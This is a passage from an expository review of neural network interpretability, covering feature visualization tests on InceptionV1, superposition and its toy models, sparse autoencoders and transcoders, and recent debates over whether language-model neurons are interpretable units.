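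The argument for optimised images is that they show what causes a channel to activate, and a second experiment tested this more directly. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activated a channel and made two versions of each, covering a square patch in a different place. Participants had to choose the version that would activate the channel more. Someone who knew that the channel responded to a dog's eyes, for example, should choose the version with the eyes visible.

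People were right 68% of the time with optimised images, 66% to 67% with photographs and other kinds of reference image, and 60% with no reference images. Simple rules, such as choosing the version in which the main object is visible, were right 63% of the time without any information about the channel. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the other participants.

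Even if everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the activation, as Olah and colleagues argue, people may still fail to work out which part matters. The test was hard, because a square patch often covers several things at once, and its results varied a lot between channels. But they don't support the idea that optimised images reveal causes better than photographs do.

### Whether optimised images show normal behaviour

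An optimised image could also mislead if the network processes it differently from a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, each of which stands for a known category. In every earlier layer, they compared the activations produced by an optimised image of a category, such as cats, with those produced by photographs of that category. They scored similarity on a scale from 0, the typical similarity between photographs of different categories, to 1, the typical similarity between photographs of the same category.

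Through the first two thirds of the network, the score was close to 0. In those layers, an image optimised for the cat class was about as similar to photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes as to photographs of cats. The score rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

The check does not directly test the early detectors, because it used images optimised for last-layer neurons. Those images have to pass through the whole network, while an image optimised for a neuron in mixed3a passes through only a few layers. Drawings and weights also provide evidence for the curve and high-low frequency detectors. The dog-head detector is more open to doubt, because it lies deeper and the evidence for it depends more on the optimised image.

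Geirhos and colleagues also make a mathematical argument. Suppose a researcher knows which images give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, and wants to predict its activation for some other image. Guessing the midpoint can never be wrong by more than:

(f_max − f_min) / 2

They prove that, for neural networks in general, no method that uses only the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error. For example, two neurons could have identical optimised images, with both outputting 1 for the same picture of a dog's head and 0 for the same blank image, while one outputs 0.9 for cars and the other 0.1.

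This result describes the worst case, and trained neurons may be far from it. It would help if a neuron's activation changed only slowly as the image changes, but the curve detectors fail that condition because they were very sensitive to tiny changes in a drawing. Someone with access to a network can also manipulate its visualizations so that they no longer reflect how it responds to photographs.

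More recent evidence is mixed. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied feature visualization to a model of brain activity, where some of the answers are already known from neuroscience. For a region known to respond to faces, the method reliably produced face-like images. But the image with the highest activation was not always the clearest face, and the paper recommends choosing examples by eye from several runs. Choosing by eye gives better illustrations but weakens the evidence, because a researcher who expects a face will tend to choose the image that looks most like one.

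In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tried to make the images more natural, after finding that existing methods still produced repetitive patterns and irrelevant details in newer networks. They adjust an image until its activations in earlier layers are distributed like those from real photographs, rather than maximising a neuron's activation. They also give less weight to activations that do not affect the neuron, so that the image for a beak detector does not include the grass behind many birds. People found the results easier to understand. But for neurons inside the network, the reference photographs are the ones that activate the neuron most, so the image is no longer an independent check on those photographs.

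### Why the strongest photographs mislead

Photographs avoid the problem of unnatural images, but the strongest examples are a small and unusual sample. Ding and colleagues searched 41 million crops of photographs and found that only 0.006% excited a mouse neuron about as much as its optimised images did. A neuron's top examples come from a similarly extreme end of its range, and weaker activations may make up most of what it passes on to later layers. Borowski and colleagues point out that something that produces 70% of the maximum activation might never appear among the extremes. If a dog-head neuron responded to teddy bears at that level, its strongest examples could still all be dogs.

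Weaker activations can even have a different meaning. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that blocking only a certain range of a neuron's activations in a language model could disrupt one concept while damaging others less than blocking the whole neuron did. The lowest activations can be informative too. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) examines both the most and least activating images for neurons in the monkey visual system, because particular features also suppress many of these neurons. In InceptionV1, researchers can see suppression only in the values before the rectifier, as they did for curve neuron 3b:379.

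Even a larger sample of photographs cannot separate properties that nearly always occur together, such as a dog's eyes and its face. The best defence of "Zoom In" is that it combines methods that can correct one another. An optimised image can separate an eye from a face, and photographs can show whether the neuron responds to eyes in practice. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend using the two together, and suggest treating optimised images as a source of ideas to test by other means. But in an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, people did no better with a mixture of five photographs and four optimised images than with photographs alone.

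If researchers use only the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly, both methods show only its strongest responses, so combining them still misses the weaker ones. For the early detectors, researchers filled this gap with drawn curves and waves, which they could vary gradually while recording weak responses as well as strong ones. The 3D model that Olah and colleagues proposed could do the same for the dog-head detector. Researchers could turn the head gradually, remove its fur or reshape it into a fox's, and see when the neuron stops responding.

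## Whether the basic unit is a neuron, a direction or something else

"Zoom In" includes a counterexample to the idea that every neuron has a single meaning. Neuron 4e:55, in one of InceptionV1's later layers, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues ruled out a subtle property shared by all three, because images optimised to activate the neuron showed cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

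Polysemantic neurons such as 4e:55 make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron that detects only curves excites one that detects only circles, the weights between them are easy to interpret. But if both neurons have five meanings, the weights combine 25 pairs of meanings that nobody can consider separately. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a later neuron might reflect cats, cars or both. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could either "unfold" a network so that each meaning got its own unit, or train networks without polysemantic neurons.

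Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote "Zoom In", now disputes its example of the cat-and-car neuron. He went back to InceptionV1 and concluded that the neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to a report by the news site Newsroom America (2026). Drawings of a plain V would test this directly, since they should activate the neuron if he is right.

### Superposition

"Zoom In" draws its explanation for polysemantic neurons from another circuit in InceptionV1. A neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars by combining evidence of windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and has no pure car detector. Olah and colleagues called this *superposition* and suggested that it frees neurons for other uses. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can still distinguish the two.

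The simplest case has three features and two neurons. Give each feature a direction, with 120 degrees between them:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a feature is active, it adds its direction to the two neurons' activations. The next layer reads each feature by taking the dot product with its direction, then applies a rectifier. (The two neurons themselves can be negative here, because the rectifier comes only at this reading step.)

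| Active features | Readings before the rectifier | Readings after it |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature comes through perfectly, because the rectifier removes the interference. Two active features each come through at half strength, and three cancel out.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the features are active. Suppose each is independently either 0 or 1, and is 1 with probability p. Two active features are each off by 0.5, for a total squared error of 0.5, and three are each off by 1, for a total of 3. The average squared error is:

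0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3 × p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give two of the features a neuron each and always guess p for the third. This gives an average squared error of p(1 − p). Superposition has a lower error when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.1 its error is 0.0165, compared with 0.09 for the alternative, but at p = 0.5 its error is 0.56, compared with 0.25.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. Their network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list of activations h and then tries to recover it:

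h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and b is an adjustment that can cancel small amounts of interference. With five features and two neurons, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the rectifier never stored more features than it had neurons. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

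If networks do this, the claim that features are the units of a network has to be about directions. In the example with three features, the second neuron rises with the second feature and falls with the third, so anyone who studied that neuron alone would call it polysemantic, even though each of the three directions has one meaning. However, a layer has a fixed number of neurons but unlimited directions, and nothing in the network marks which directions are features.

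The toy network proves superposition is possible, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carried over to real networks. The original evidence in InceptionV1 was the car circuit, which Cammarata and Olah found in 2019. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now calls it an error. It is the only circuit of its kind he has ever seen, and he says no later neuron reads the car signal back out of the dog neurons. Without such a neuron, there is little reason to think the network is storing a car feature in the dog neurons.

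Cammarata instead blames InceptionV1's messy later layers mainly on its design. When he trained a version with more recent design improvements, on the same data and at the same size, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general, but did not mix unrelated things. He presents all this as a working hypothesis. His results are good evidence that designers can avoid polysemantic neurons, but weaker evidence about what 4e:55 does, because the improved version is a different network.

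### The missing curve detectors

Researchers who look for directions mostly use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f(x) is the strength of that feature for a given image. Training penalises errors in the sum. It also penalises large strengths, so only a few features are active at once.

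Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. The ten curve neurons in one of these layers, mixed3b, leave some orientations uncovered. The autoencoder for mixed3b had eight times as many features as input activations. Some of its features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others detected curves at several of the missing orientations. These additional features are the best evidence from InceptionV1 that some features are directions rather than neurons, because Gorton confirmed them with drawn curves as well as photographs. However, they don't show that the layer represents unrelated features with the same neurons, since several curve neurons could jointly represent an orientation between their own.

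Gorton also examined neuron 3b:359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. It split mainly into three features, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the double feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. As the penalty rose, the double feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This fits superposition, but the result may partly reflect the researchers' choice of penalty. Another neuron, which preferred boundaries with fur on one side, appeared to split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one.

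Gorton describes these as examples. She thinks they represent a wider trend, but she did not set out to show this systematically.

### What should count as a feature

Features are harder to define if they don't have to be neurons. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and were not fully satisfied with any.

One possible definition, that a feature is any function of the input, doesn't explain why "cat" seems basic and "cat plus car" seems like a mixture, because both count equally as features.

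Another option is to require that a feature be a property people can understand, which is close to the "meaningful feature" of "Zoom In". This would exclude any property a network uses that people don't yet understand. If AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on a chemical structure unknown to scientists, that structure would not count as a feature until someone understood it.

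Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with a third definition in mind, in which a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. This definition allows for features nobody understands yet, and it counts "cat" and "car" as separate features even if a small network combines them in one neuron. They admit that it is slightly circular, and it does not specify how large the network must be. In Cammarata's experiments, a neuron for cars in general was replaced by neurons for many specific kinds of car as the network grew, so the list of features would depend on the network size chosen.

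Elhage and colleagues also separate two properties that "Zoom In" had combined. *Decomposability* means researchers can break a layer's activity into features they can understand independently. *Linearity* means each feature corresponds to a direction. A network could have decomposability without linearity.

### Circles, and regularities without a feature

The days of the week are an example of a feature that seems to need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025) that language models arrange the days, and also the months, around a circle. If Monday is day 0, day k has the coordinates:

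(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, 0.62, so the first direction alone cannot distinguish them. Changing where a model represents a day on the circle changed its answers to questions such as which day falls two days after Monday. This suggests that the model uses the circle to calculate.

A defender of directions can say the circle is two features, one for each coordinate. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one calls a feature. But counting the coordinates as features gives up on features being meaningful, since neither coordinate means anything obvious by itself. The whole circle is meaningful, but it is not a single direction.

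Neurons may still carry out the calculation. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues that traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. The model reuses this mechanism for months, weekdays and hours, and the neurons fall into groups that repeat with different periods. In this case the model represents a day with the circle and does the arithmetic with these neurons.

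Lewis Smith makes a more general objection in *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024). He argues that networks may contain many interpretable features without consisting entirely of them, because a system can behave in a regular way without any part that represents the regularity. In an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a chess program tends to bring its queen out early even though none of its rules mentions doing so. If Smith is right, this would undermine the claim in "Zoom In" that features are fundamental, but not its claim about the typical neuron, and researchers could still study the features that do exist.

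### The return to neurons in language models

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Much of the field turned from studying individual neurons to using sparse autoencoders.

Learned features have problems of their own. They only approximate the original activations, which leaves some of what the model does unexplained. They can also fail to match their apparent meaning. For instance, a feature that seems to mean "animal" might stay inactive for dogs because a separate dog feature already covers them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary neurons would work just as well.

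They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences, such as "The athlete that the managers", where the next word should be "like" rather than "likes". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice, kept the top contributors as the circuit, and fixed all the other neurons at their average activations. If m is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb, then:

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

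"Nothing" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. If m is 5 for the whole model, 1 for nothing and 4.6 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. Completeness is the same formula applied to the model without the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Circuits of about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, came about as close to both ideals as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues think earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because researchers had measured the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons directly made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating contributions closed the remaining gap. The main test covered only four sentence patterns and a choice between two forms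 of a verb.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many learned features are essentially single neurons. They studied 13 *transcoders*, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate an MLP's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. In late layers, around half of the active features closely matched a single neuron. When they trained transcoders twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times were these neuron-like ones. This is evidence against the other features being real units of the model, since real units should not depend on the transcoder's starting point.

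But the other features may still capture something that neurons miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. In another case, the model represented "red" with three polysemantic neurons, and transcoder features that combined two to four neurons had clearer meanings.

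### Causal effect and meaning

A circuit can be small and faithful even if nobody understands its parts. Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, which is good evidence that the description was right, but it does not show that the other 234 neurons have a clear meaning.

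Cammarata makes the stronger claim that neurons are meaningful. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, he counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% were not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job. During training, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one meaning that grew, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. The news report on his essay also quotes sceptics, including Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

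In a follow-up that included Cammarata, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another Qwen model in more detail. They define a neuron by its function in circuits and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as a secondary question. Most neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject.

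They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models, allowing the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore be proportionally sparser but still harder to read, because a person tracing a circuit has more neurons to examine.

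A neuron's meaning can also look different depending on whether researchers examine its inputs or its outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that promotes the word "John" both when the answer to a prompt is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output has one clear meaning even though its inputs have little in common. Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by their outputs and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron whose output has one clear meaning is not necessarily a pure feature in the sense of "Zoom In", which defines features by the inputs they respond to.

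For some behaviours, the natural unit may be a group of neurons. Shilov and colleagues searched ten million prompts for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly work together. One group of six, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing all six greatly changed most predictions. The researchers instead kept only those six, plus four neurons that rank among the most important on more than 20% of prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. Most predictions stayed almost the same. Removing any one of the six made almost no difference because the others compensated, so a test that removed neurons one at a time would have missed all of them.

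Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The other prompts may depend on computations spread over many more neurons, or on small groups that the search failed to find. The search examined only the last token of each prompt, so it could not find groups that work across several words.
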